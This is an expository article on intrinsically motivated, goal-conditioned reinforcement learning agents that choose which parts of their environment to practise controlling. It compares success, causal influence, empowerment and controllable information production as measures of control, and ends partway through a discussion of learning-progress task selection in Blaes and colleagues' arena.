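# Intrinsically motivated task-planning agents that choose which parts of their environment to control

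## Goals, rewards and plans

Intrinsically motivated task-planning agents are learning programs that practise controlling their surroundings without being given a task. The usual example is a robot in an unfamiliar room with a few objects and no instructions. It could learn to steer itself across the floor, try to shift a heavy crate, or spend all day on a curtain that stirs in the draught whatever the robot does. Some of these efforts will succeed quickly and some never will. Moving the crate may require a forklift, which is of no use to the robot until it can drive itself. The robot therefore has to decide what to learn to control first. Blaes, Vlastelica Pogančić and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Control What You Can* by building an agent that works out its own order of practice and plans chains of learned skills.

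### States, actions and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, give the standard set-up. Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent perceives the state, a description of how things stand (for the robot, perhaps the positions and speeds of everything in the room), and picks an action, such as a force to apply to its wheels. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state the probability of taking each action, and learning means searching for a policy with a high expected total of future reward:

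V(s) = E[ rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + … ]

V(s) is the value of state s under the policy, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds about 0.39 to the value.

In ordinary applications the reward is extrinsic, meaning that a designer or user defines a score for a task they want done. A chess program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This works well when the score gives the agent enough information to learn from, but badly when the score is zero nearly all the time. A robot that earns a point only when a crate reaches a marked spot may push things around for weeks and receive only zeros.

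Reinforcement learning theory does not specify where the reward comes from. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) stresses that a well-posed problem needs only a function from states to numbers, and that the critic, his term for the part that computes the reward, can equally well be inside the robot. The same learning algorithms therefore work with a reward that the agent computes from its own experience, though people disagree about whether such an agent is still a reward maximiser.

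Planning means using a model of the environment to evaluate and improve a policy before acting. A world model is one that the agent has learned from experience and that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A reward-maximising planner uses such a model to find the actions with the highest expected total of a fixed extrinsic reward.

Planning every motor command is impractical for a task that takes a thousand steps, so Sutton and colleagues introduced the option, a learned skill that a planner can treat as one action. An option has a policy, a stopping condition, and a set of states in which it can start. In their example, open-the-door has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, a stopping condition that is met when the door is open, and a starting set limited to states where a door is present. A single action is an option that lasts one step, so a planner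 can combine actions and options freely.

Sequences of options behave much like sequences of actions, except that option B cannot run if option A stops in a state outside B's starting set. This restriction matters a great deal for tool use. "Drive somewhere" followed by "lift the tool" is a useful plan only if the driving ends at the tool. An agent without a teacher must choose for itself where the earlier skill should stop so that the later one can begin.

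### What a goal is

An agent that sets its own goals needs them in a form it can store, compare and pass to a policy. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description of what to achieve and R is a function that measures its achievement.

If the goal is to put a box at the point (3, 7), the description z is the pair of numbers (3, 7). The function R reads the box's coordinates from the current state and might return minus the squared distance to the target. With the box at (6, 3), the result is −25, and it rises to 0 as the box reaches the target. A designer could also choose an R that returns 1 within some tolerance of the target and 0 elsewhere. The description z doesn't have to be a position. Some of the systems that Colas and colleagues survey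 take sentences as goals, such as "grow any blue object", and R is then a classifier that checks whether the state fits the sentence.

Both halves are necessary. Without R the agent has no means of telling whether it has succeeded, and without z the policy has nothing to aim by. (There are wider definitions. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, treat a goal as a ranking of whole distributions of experience, which is more than an agent needs for moving boxes.)

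A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state and the description z and returns an action. One such policy can cover every target position in the room, whereas an ordinary policy would cover only one. The agent can also learn from failed attempts. Suppose it tries to move the box to (3, 7) and the box ends up at (5, 5). The learning algorithm can relabel the rollout as a successful attempt to bring the box to (5, 5). Colas and colleagues say this technique, called hindsight learning, dramatically reduces the amount of experience that goal-conditioned agents need.

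Once z is fixed, a goal-conditioned policy is very nearly an option, because the policy selects the actions and R signals when to stop. A planner can then choose among goals, such as "be at the tool" or "have the tool at the crate", while the lower-level policies determine which forces to apply.

In the standard version of the problem, the agent is not yet independent, because engineers fix the set of goals in advance and assign them one by one. Colas and colleagues propose the word autotelic, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end), for agents that represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals. They apply it broadly, to any system in which the agent selects the goals. In the simplest such systems, the designer still supplies the goal descriptions, the range of permitted goals and the achievement functions, and the agent chooses which goals to pursue. More advanced agents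 also learn some or all of these components.

### Motivation by prediction and motivation by control

Without an extrinsic reward, an agent that picks its own goals has to use intrinsic motivation to choose them. Intrinsic motivation is a learning signal, such as surprise or progress, that the agent computes from its own experience and not from success at a task someone set.

People easily confuse intrinsic motivation with internal motivation. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* separates the two with the example of a child doing homework. A child who works to avoid a parent's punishment has an external and extrinsic motive. A child who works because good marks may one day lead to a dream job has an internal motive, since no one else is applying pressure, but it is still extrinsic because the homework serves a further end. Only a child who enjoys the sums has an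 intrinsic motive. Similarly, a robot that heads for its charger when its battery runs low has an internal motivation but not an intrinsic one. Its signal depends on what one particular sensor measures, whereas an agent can compute surprise, an intrinsic signal, for any stream of numbers.

Oudeyer and Kaplan divide most intrinsic reward signals into two families: knowledge-based signals, which concern prediction, and competence-based signals, which concern control. In the first family, the agent predicts its sensor readings, and its reward depends on the prediction error or a related measure, such as novelty or information gained. An agent with competence-based motivation sets a goal and tries to reach it. Its reward depends on how far it got or how its success is changing.

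Only competence-based motivation needs goals, because an outcome counts as a success or a failure only against a target that the agent held beforehand. A prediction can be tested against whatever happens next, so the robot can collect prediction errors just by watching the curtain. Oudeyer and Kaplan expressly include such passive watching. If the crate slides half a metre to the left, the event may be surprising, but it shows control only if the robot was trying to move the crate to the left.

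Colas and colleagues observe that researchers mostly use knowledge-based signals to supplement rare extrinsic rewards and keep an agent exploring, while they use competence-based signals to build a repertoire of skills when there is no extrinsic task. The two families overlap in practice. Practising skills produces data that can train a world model, and an agent that seeks competence can use surprise as a hint about where to practise, as the agent of Blaes and colleagues does.

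### From animals to robots

Both families have a history in psychology. In the 1940s the leading account of motivation was Clark Hull's theory of drives, which attributed all behaviour to bodily deficits like hunger and thirst, either directly or through learned association. Barto recounts findings that counted against it. Rhesus monkeys worked for hours at a mechanical puzzle and learned to unlatch it without food or water as a reward. Rats crossed electrified grids to explore new spaces. Children begin exploring so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that exploration leads to food.

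One repair was to add separate drives for exploration, manipulation and other such behaviours. White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, thought this would stretch the concept of a drive until it lost its meaning. As Barto reports the argument, exploration does not respond to a tissue deficit and has no moment of satisfaction like the end of a meal. Animals also seek out novelty, whereas a drive should lead them to reduce it. White grouped exploration, manipulation and play under competence, by which he meant effective interaction with the environment, and posited a general urge towards it that fills the "spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis". He claimed that the drive theories were incomplete, but not that they were wrong about hunger.

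Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, based machine curiosity on prediction by rewarding an agent whenever its world model predicted wrongly. (Schmidhuber (2010) dates the idea to 1990.) The agent seeks out situations that it predicts badly. As the model improves there, the reward fades and the agent moves on, which is the "boredom" of the title. The method fails where events are random, because the model never improves, so the agent keeps receiving reward and never leaves.

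Schmidhuber identified this flaw himself and, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), published the same year, proposed rewarding the agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for prediction error. In a simulated world of 100 states, some with random reactions and some with regular ones, the error on the regular reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. This was a toy world and random exploration is a weak baseline, but the idea of rewarding change in error lasted, and competence-based systems later applied it to success rates.

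The two traditions still differ over the purpose of exploration. According to Barto, Schmidhuber holds that intrinsic motivation exists to help build an accurate world model. Barto's own view, which he traces to White, is that intrinsic motivation is useful for acquiring a broad set of reusable skills. He thinks models help, but they can be small and local, covering only what a given skill requires. From 2004 onwards, he and his colleagues combined this idea with options, so that an agent can use the skills it acquires out of interest as building blocks for solving later problems.

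Developmental robotics, which uses robots to model how children's abilities grow, drew on both traditions. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) asked whether a machine could have something like a child's attraction to novel situations, and presented a mechanism for it called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) found the psychological theories too loose to program and sometimes inconsistent, and published a typology of computational approaches. Robots in this field learned locomotion and even nested tool use, but mostly with algorithms that handled raw images poorly and generalised little. From the late 2010s, researchers began to rebuild these ideas with deep neural networks and goal-conditioned policies, as in *Control What You Can*.

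### An arena with five things to control

Blaes and colleagues reduce the problem of the robot in the room to a form small enough to analyse. Their arena is a walled square, 20 units on a side, in a physics simulator. The agent is a ball that moves against friction by applying forces along the two axes. The arena also contains four objects. One is a tool that the agent can easily pick up, and another is a heavy object that the agent can move only with the tool. The other two are distractors.

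| Part of the arena | How it behaves | Best possible success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own position | Responds to the agent's forces | 100% |
| Tool | Moves with the agent after pick-up | 100% |
| Heavy object | Moves only when the agent has the tool | 100% |
| "50% object" | Responds in half of the rollouts, stays fixed in the others | 50% |
| Random object | Wanders on its own; the agent cannot influence it | 0% |

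Even a flawless agent would therefore average 70%. Like the curtain, the random object will always cause prediction errors, and no amount of practice will let the agent control it.

The agent perceives the full state. With four objects, this is 16 numbers: the agent's position and velocity, each object's position, and a flag for each object that records whether the agent is holding it. The designers group the position coordinates into five goal spaces, one for each row of the table, and this grouping is the main knowledge they give the agent. They do not tell it that one pair of coordinates is its own location and another is a tool's, which pairs it can influence, or whether any pair depends on another.

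Each rollout begins with a random arrangement of the arena. The agent chooses which of the five goal spaces to work on, and the environment draws the target position at random. In the terms of Colas and colleagues, this is autotelic in the modest sense, since the agent selects the kind of goal but not the exact spot. The agent succeeds if it brings the chosen part within one unit of the target in 1,600 steps or fewer.

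To get the heavy object to the target, the agent has to drive to the tool, take the tool to the object, and then move to the target with both. The arena is large enough that an agent applying forces at random will seldom bump into the tool, let alone carry it to the right place.

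## What it means to control a part of the environment

An agent that bumps into a tool and sends it sliding has affected the tool, but whether it controls the tool depends on the definition. Three definitions are in common use. Success measures whether the agent can bring the tool to a chosen place. Causal influence measures whether the agent's next action makes a difference to where the tool goes. Empowerment measures how many distinguishable futures the agent could bring about. The three mostly agree on whether a robot controls its own wheels, but they give different answers for drifting objects, distant tools and other agents.

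### Success

For Blaes and colleagues, the agent controls a goal space once it can reach any goal there that the environment allows, such as moving a box to any spot on the floor. They score each rollout as follows:

succ = 1 if ‖s(t) − g‖² ≤ δ at any time step t, and 0 otherwise

Here s(t) is the current value of the goal space, g is the goal, and δ is the tolerance, which is 1 in the arena. Competence is the average of succ over the last ten attempts at the task.

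Because the targets are random, this average covers the whole range of goals. The score alone doesn't distinguish between an agent that can push the box only into the left half of the arena and one that can push it anywhere but loses hold of it half the time, since both would score about 50%. Ten attempts is also a small sample: an agent with a true success rate of 50% will score 30% or less about one time in six.

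Competence measures how well the agent can control something with the policies it has learned so far. A tool can be perfectly controllable even though a beginner's competence with it is close to zero. Competence is useful for tracking practice because it rises as the agent improves. But a low score can mean either that the object is uncontrollable or that the agent is still bad at controlling it.

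### Causal influence

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that influence comes and goes. A robot arm can move a cup only when it is close enough to touch it. They define the agent's influence on object j in state s as the conditional mutual information between the action A and the object's next state S′ⱼ:

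Cʲ(s) = I(S′ⱼ ; A | S = s) = H(S′ⱼ | s) − H(S′ⱼ | A, s)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely squares has 2 bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the object's next position when the action is unknown, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the action is known. The difference is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the object's next position.

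A numerical example can use a simplified arena, a grid on which the agent moves north, south, east or west with equal probability. The random object jumps by itself to one of its four neighbouring squares. The agent is already touching the 50% object, which moves in the direction the agent pushes it half the time and otherwise stays put.

| Part of the arena | Uncertainty, action unknown | Uncertainty, action known | Influence |
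| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's own position | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 50% object | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Random object | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Heavy object, without the tool | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the second row, the 50% object stays put with probability 1/2 and moves to each of the four neighbouring squares with probability 1/8, so its entropy is ½ × 1 + 4 × ⅛ × 3 = 2 bits. When the push is known, the only uncertainty left is whether the object moves, which is 1 bit. Information theorists call this an erasure channel, because half the messages arrive intact and the other half arrive blank.

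(In the original arena, a single coin flip settles the whole rollout, and the agent can't perceive how it came out. The figure of 1 bit therefore holds before the first push. For an agent that remembers the result, it is 2 bits or 0 for the rest of the rollout.)

Three of the four rows start from the same 2 bits of uncertainty, so unpredictability is a poor guide to control. Seitzer and colleagues checked this in simulation by using different measures to rank states by how likely the agent was to have influence over an object. They scored each ranking by average precision, where 1 is perfect. On a task of sliding an object along a line, their measure scored 0.98 and plain entropy 0.47. With a robot arm that picks up objects, the scores were 0.96 and 0.73. Even the simulator's record of physical contact scored only 0.78 and 0.77 on the two tasks, perhaps because an arm can influence an object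 that it is about to touch.

If the arm is next to the cup and pulls away, this definition counts the cup's staying still as an effect of the action, because a different action would have moved it. Seitzer and colleagues accept this consequence, though it seems odd at first. They treat influence as a property of the situation rather than of the particular action, so the agent has influence whenever predicting the outcome requires knowing the action. They also prove that whether the agent has influence doesn't depend on the action probabilities, provided that every action has some chance of being chosen. The number of bits does depend on these probabilities, which they set to be uniform.

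The agent has to estimate all this from experience, so it trains a world model that predicts a bell curve over the object's next position for each state and action. It then samples 64 actions and compares each prediction with the average of all 64 predictions. If the predictions are all the same, the action makes no difference and the influence is zero.

With this quantity as its only reward, the simulated arm learned within 2,000 rollouts to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air, where the object follows every movement of the hand. When Seitzer and colleagues added the quantity to an extrinsic reward for picking and placing, the arm reached 60% success four times faster than without it.

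### Influence as a reward for a walking robot

*CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to a four-legged robot that pushes objects with its body. A high-level policy chooses a velocity command five times a second, and a low-level policy turns it into leg movements. The high-level policy receives a reward for having the object at the target, a bonus for causal influence over the object, and a small penalty for abrupt changes of command. The target reward is zero until the object arrives, so at the beginning the robot has little to learn from except the influence bonus.

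CAIMAN was compared in simulation with a reward for standing near the object and with random network distillation, a curiosity method that rewards unfamiliar states. When the path was clear, nearly every method learned the task to some degree. When walls blocked the direct path, only CAIMAN and a version of the curiosity method that used only the object's state had notable success, and CAIMAN finished higher. Applying the curiosity method to the full state produced aimless wandering in every task. In a further test with a cart on two fixed wheels and two castors, CAIMAN succeeded about 90% of the time, level with the best alternative.

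Yuan and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real robot, a Unitree Go2, which pushed a 5.5 kg box to its target without further training, in one case around a wall. They give no success rate for these runs.

Comparing the two curiosity methods suggests that much of the benefit comes from telling the robot which object matters. The designers also supplied a rough rule of physics that an object moves if the robot is close to it and moving towards it. The world model learned only corrections to this rule, and a version that had to learn everything from scratch failed in the tasks with walls. *CAIMAN* is good evidence that influence helps a robot explore once someone has picked the object, but it does not show whether a robot could use the measure of influence to discover which objects it can control.

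### Empowerment

Causal influence covers a single time step. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, had already proposed a measure for longer stretches. They treat the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel, with a sequence of n actions as the message and a later sensor reading as the received signal. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information that can get through:

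𝔈ₙ(s) = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ | s), where the maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences

Because empowerment is a maximum over action distributions, it depends on what the agent could do, not on how it currently acts. The causal influence measure of Seitzer and colleagues is therefore a lower bound on empowerment for one step and one object.

In a deterministic world, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in a survey also titled *Empowerment*. Four moves that lead to four different squares give log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the same as before. They report a 10 × 10 maze in which five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most cramped squares (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits in the best connected ones (46).

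As first defined, empowerment covers everything the agent senses. The designer can apply it to one part of the environment by restricting the sensor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a matrix that selects the state components the agent seeks to control. For example, selecting the two coordinates of the heavy object gives the agent's empowerment over that object.

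Over one step, the agent's empowerment over the heavy object is 0, as in the table. Suppose the tool is three squares east of the agent and the heavy object is two squares beyond the tool. The agent picks up the tool by reaching its square, and can then move the heavy object by reaching the object's square and carrying it along. For any horizon up to five moves, empowerment over the heavy object is still 0. With six moves, the agent can go east five times and then either carry the object one square in any of the four directions or leave it where it is. That makes five possible outcomes, so empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits.

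Only 4 of the 4,096 possible six-move sequences shift the object. If the agent chose its moves at random, the mutual information would be about 0.013 bits. That value roughly corresponds to a novice, who moves the heavy object only by rare accident, while 2.3 bits corresponds to an agent that has learned the right sequence.

### Cases where the definitions disagree

The random object can succeed without the agent's help. Under the formula of Blaes and colleagues, an attempt succeeds if the object is within one unit of the target at any moment in the rollout. Even if the object never moved, a random target would fall that close to it about 0.8% of the time (a circle of area π in a square of area 400), and the object's movement adds further chances. One accidental success in ten attempts raises competence to 10%, while both influence and empowerment stay at zero. Blaes and colleagues assign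 the random object a figure of 0%, treating such accidents as negligible.

Yuan and colleagues count a success only if the object is at the target when the rollout ends, which removes most of these accidents but not all. A better check would compare these rollouts with ones in which the agent was working on something else. If the object reaches its target just as often in both, the agent isn't controlling it. Seitzer and colleagues simulated this kind of situation with a rotating table that moves an object without the robot's help. Across their simulated tasks, including this one, they trained the agent more often on past rollouts in which it had more influence. It learned 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as with a standard scheme that favours experiences with large errors in predicted value.

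Conversely, an agent can influence an object without being able to steer it. Suppose the agent can either tip a vase off a table or leave it alone. The two actions have clearly different results, so the agent has 1 bit of influence over the vase, the same as over the 50% object. But it can push the 50% object to any spot in half of the rollouts, whereas it cannot control where the pieces of the vase come to rest. Mutual information measures how many outcomes an observer could tell apart. Only the success measure directly tests whether the agent can choose an outcome and bring it about.

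How much an agent can control also depends on whether it can observe results as it acts. Each throw of a die is random, but an agent that can keep throwing until it sees a five can reliably produce a five. Most work on empowerment uses open-loop sequences, which the agent fixes in advance and carries out without observing the results. If the die shows a three, an open-loop agent's only effective choice is whether to throw at all, and the capacity is about 0.66 bits. If the agent can look after each throw and stop when it likes, the capacity approaches log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. Feedback matters for a robot that nudges a box towards a target and corrects as it goes, although Salge and colleagues expect feedback to make little difference in most scenarios.

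The horizon matters just as much. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) recommends several steps over one because a single transition captures only part of the agent's control over its future. For example, the agent can control the heavy object only after fetching the tool, which takes many steps. But a longer horizon isn't always better. In the 10 × 10 maze, an agent with 100 moves can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits everywhere and can't be used to rank positions. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Measuring control by success also involves a horizon, which is the timeout. With a timeout of 50 steps, the heavy object would look uncontrollable to any agent that needed longer to fetch the tool.

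Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a certain neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. In their grid world with a pushable box, an agent that senses the box has more empowerment near the box than elsewhere. If the agent can't sense the box, its empowerment is the same everywhere, even though it can still push the box.

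None of the three definitions distinguishes control that comes from the agent's own abilities from control that lasts only as long as another agent cooperates. If a porter opens a door whenever a robot rings, the robot has 1 bit of control over the door. If the porter responds only half the time, at random, the capacity falls to 0.32 bits, and if he never responds, it is zero. A doorbell with a loose wire would give the same values if it failed equally often.

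*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports experiments in which an agent's empowerment falls when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour is hard to predict, so agents that maximise empowerment avoid colliding with others. According to Salge and colleagues, when two agents both maximise empowerment, both end up with high empowerment in some settings, while in others one can gain only at the other's expense. The single-agent formula doesn't carry over directly to such cases, because what one agent's actions can achieve depends on what the other is doing.

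### Measuring control without choosing the variables

Influence and empowerment both require somebody to decide which variables to compare. Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, object that this builds the designer's bias into the agent's motivation. They propose a quantity that depends on the dynamics of the whole system:

CIP = the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents of the system under open-loop control

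A Lyapunov exponent is the rate λ at which two almost identical trajectories separate, where the gap between them grows like e^(λt). A one-metre pendulum with all its weight at the tip has no positive exponent when it hangs down, because a small disturbance stays small. When the pendulum is balanced upright, a small uncorrected tilt grows about 23-fold every second, which is an exponent of about 3.1 per second, so the upright pendulum has the higher score. Shah and Tiomkin prove that optimal feedback never increases this instability, and they interpret the instability without feedback as the amount of disorder a good controller can control.

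They tested the idea with a planner that samples many sequences of motor commands, picks the one with the highest CIP after a penalty for effort, carries out its first command and plans again. The planner controlled four simulated systems that all started in the hanging position: a pole on a cart, a double pendulum, a triple pendulum, and a flat humanoid figure hanging from its feet. The score is the height of the tip or head near the end of the run, where 0 is hanging and 1 is fully upright.

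| System | CIP | Empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pole on cart | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Double pendulum | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Triple pendulum | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Humanoid | 0.93 | 0.40 |

Five other intrinsic motives did worse than CIP on every system, and the highest score among them was 0.62. These results are striking for an agent without extrinsic reward, but the test suits CIP because all four systems have an unstable upright position, where CIP is high, and the score is height. The empowerment agent had the same access to the dynamics but used a different planner, so part of its deficit may come from the search. In a fifth environment, a ball in a box with no unstable balance point, the CIP agent stayed away from the walls, which is sensible but doesn't show much skill.

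CIP has a more basic problem as a measure of control over a part of the environment. Its formula uses the sensitivity of the next state to the current state but leaves out its sensitivity to the action. A double pendulum swinging chaotically inside a locked glass case would therefore add to the total, although the agent cannot touch it. A ball rolling across a flat floor with friction has no positive exponent, even if the agent can steer it anywhere. An agent can use CIP to find states where small differences grow quickly in systems it can already act on, but not to find out which of five objects it could learn to move.

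### What the agent has to know in advance

CIP does not require choosing variables, but it needs the derivatives of the dynamics, which are available in a few simulators but not in the real world. Shah and Tiomkin hope to obtain them from learned world models. Their planner also plans only a short way ahead and can get stuck in a position that is decent but not the best.

Calculating empowerment requires a list of possible actions, a choice of sensors, a horizon, and a model of where each action sequence leads. It doesn't require dividing the world into objects, but without that division it gives a single number for everything the sensors measure. The model takes the most computation. Four possible actions make 4,096 sequences over six steps and about a trillion over twenty, so exact calculation is infeasible for a task that takes hundreds of steps, and researchers use approximations.

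Measuring causal influence requires only one step of prediction, but the agent must know which numbers in the state belong to which object. Seitzer and colleagues also assume that the agent perceives the full state, since a hidden common cause could make an action appear to move something it doesn't affect. The world model must also be accurate, and they found that neural networks sometimes fail to learn the connection between an action and an object. *CAIMAN* met these requirements with a hand-written rule of physics and a motion-capture system that tracked everything in the room.

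Measuring control by success requires the least prior knowledge. Blaes and colleagues still supply the goal spaces, the tolerance and the timeout. They also assume that the goal spaces don't overlap and that the agent can control all the coordinates within one of them at the same time. Finding such groups in camera images is a separate research problem. The agent needs no world model to compute its competence, because it can count how often its attempts succeed. But it has to run rollouts on each part of the arena to learn anything about that part, and all the rollouts on the random object are wasted.

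## How an agent decides which part to practise on

An agent that divided its practice equally among the five goal spaces would waste a fifth of its rollouts on the random object. It would also try to move the heavy object from the start, long before it could reach the tool. To choose better, it needs a score for each part of the arena that tends to be high where practice will improve its skills. Researchers have proposed prediction error, novelty, surprise, empowerment and learning progress as scores, and these would lead the same agent to practise on quite different parts.

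### Prediction error and the noisy television

Prediction error is the difference between what the world model predicts and what then happens. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used it as an agent's only reward:

rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the current observation, aₜ is the action, f is the world model's prediction, and φ(xₜ₊₁) is a compressed description of the next observation. Burda and colleagues trained agents this way in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, without using the game score. With one choice of φ, the agents still collected more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, breaking bricks produces patterns the model hasn't seen before, while losing the last life brings back the familiar opening wall. They suspect the agents did well partly because designers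 lay out games to lead a player onwards.

The arena gives the agent no guidance on which goal space to practise on. On the simplified grid, the model's best prediction for the random object is the average of the four squares it might jump to, which is the square it already occupies, so the squared error is always 1. The error for the agent's own position soon falls to 0. An agent that always practised on the goal space with the largest prediction error would therefore end up practising only on the random object.

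Researchers call this the noisy television problem, because such an agent would watch a screen of random static indefinitely. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated 3D maze and let the agent change the channel, it learned much more slowly.

One repair is to ignore whatever the agent doesn't affect. One way to learn φ does roughly this by training a network to infer which action came between two successive observations. The network then tends to keep details that depend on the action and drop the rest. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this doesn't filter out a television with a remote control, because the picture depends on the button press even though the next picture is unpredictable. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) proposes giving the model, after each event, a summary of what was unpredictable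 about the outcome, so that only the remaining error counts as reward.

### Novelty, surprise and empowerment

Novelty depends on how often the agent has visited a state, whether or not it could predict what happened there. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, define novelty as −log(N(s)/N), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and N is the total number of visits across all states. With natural logarithms, a state that receives one visit in ten scores 2.3, and one that receives one in a thousand scores 6.9.

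In the arena, the result depends heavily on what the agent counts. If it divides the floor into 400 unit squares and counts arrangements of all five parts, there are 400⁵, or about 10¹³, possible arrangements. Blaes and colleagues train for about 10⁷ steps, which could cover at most one arrangement in a million, so practically every arrangement stays novel. The random object also creates new arrangements even while the agent stands still. If the agent counts only its own position, it will spread its visits over the floor. It may then bump into the tool, but nothing in its counts will mark this as important.

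Surprise can register it. For Blaes and colleagues, a surprise occurs in goal space i at time t when the prediction error jumps far outside its usual range:

surpriseᵢ(t) = 1 if |eᵢ(t) − eᵢ(t−1)| > μᵢ + θσᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Here eᵢ is the prediction error for that goal space, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that error's step-to-step changes over all the agent's experience. The threshold θ is 5 in the arena and 3 in a second environment with a robot arm. The tool normally lies still and is easy to predict, so the first collision causes an unusually large change in error. The random object causes errors all the time, so its σᵢ is large. If its errors were independent and spread evenly between two limits, the largest possible change would be only about 2.4 standard deviations.

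A lower θ produces more false alarms. If changes in prediction error followed a bell curve, a jump of five standard deviations would occur by chance about once in 1.7 million steps, and a jump of three about once in 370. A rollout with the robot arm can last 150 steps, so with a threshold of three, about a third of full-length rollouts would contain a false alarm. Real prediction errors don't follow a bell curve, so these figures only illustrate how much less selective the lower threshold is. Surprise also fades with experience. Once the model has learned how a pushed tool moves, collisions stop producing large jumps, even if the agent still can't move the tool to a chosen place.

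Empowerment has a different weakness as a guide to practice. It is highest for the parts the agent has already mastered, so an agent that chose goal spaces by estimated empowerment would keep driving itself around the arena and neglect the heavy object.

### Learning progress

Learning progress measures how fast a quantity changes, not how large it is. In Schmidhuber's version, the quantity was prediction error. The error for the random object on the grid stays at 1, so the agent gets no reward for staying with that object.

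*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) applies the same principle to world models by rewarding improvement in the cumulative prediction error. The test environment is a 30 × 30 grid in which half of the cells show 200 random black or white pixels, redrawn on every visit. The best guess is 0.5 for each pixel, which leaves an error of √(200 × 0.25) ≈ 7.07 however long the model trains. An agent rewarded for error would keep receiving about 7 per visit to these cells, while an agent rewarded for improvement would soon receive nothing from them.

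Colas and colleagues trace the use of progress in competence to a 2007 proposal by Oudeyer and Kaplan. An agent that follows progress in its success rate should lose interest in the random object, where that rate stays close to zero, and in steering itself once it succeeds every time. A popular alternative is to choose goals of intermediate difficulty, because a success rate near one half suggests that a goal is within reach but not yet mastered. Colas and colleagues object that a middling success rate can also mean that the environment sometimes makes the goal impossible. An agent using this rule would therefore always treat the 50% object as half-learned. They recommend estimating progress over the medium term, which should distinguish the two cases.

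### The task selector of Control What You Can

Blaes and colleagues treat the choice of task as a multi-armed bandit, the standard problem of a gambler who must divide plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here the machines are the five tasks. After each rollout on task i, the selector receives the reward

rᵢ = |ρᵢ| + 0.1 × (1 if a surprise occurred in goal space i, otherwise 0)

where ρᵢ is the learning progress, the change in competence (the mean of the last ten attempts) from one attempt to the next. The absolute value means that a falling success rate also attracts practice, so the agent returns to skills it is forgetting.

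The selector keeps a value Qᵢ for each task and updates it by Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + 0.1 (rᵢ − Qᵢ). It draws the next task with probability Qᵢ / ΣQⱼ, except in one rollout in twenty, when it picks at random. A task that brings no reward loses a tenth of its value at each attempt, so after 22 attempts only about a tenth of the value is left. Because of the random picks, every task still comes up about once in a hundred rollouts, so the agent keeps trying the heavy object, which may be infeasible for thousands of rollouts and then become feasible.

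Blaes and colleagues describe the weight on surprise, 0.1, as small, but it makes a single surprise count as much as the largest possible step of progress. Progress is measured from a ten-attempt mean, which can change only by 0 or 0.1 when a new result replaces an old one. For a beginner that rarely succeeds at anything, surprise therefore determines nearly every choice of what to practise.

### Why an unreliable object looks like progress

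This measure of progress is flawed because it stays above zero for the 50% object even when the agent has nothing left to learn. Suppose the agent has mastered the object and succeeds in exactly the half of the rollouts in which it responds. Each new result replaces the one from ten attempts earlier. The two results differ half the time, and each difference moves the mean by 0.1, so the absolute change continues to average 0.05. For a task with a 100% success rate, the change is 0.

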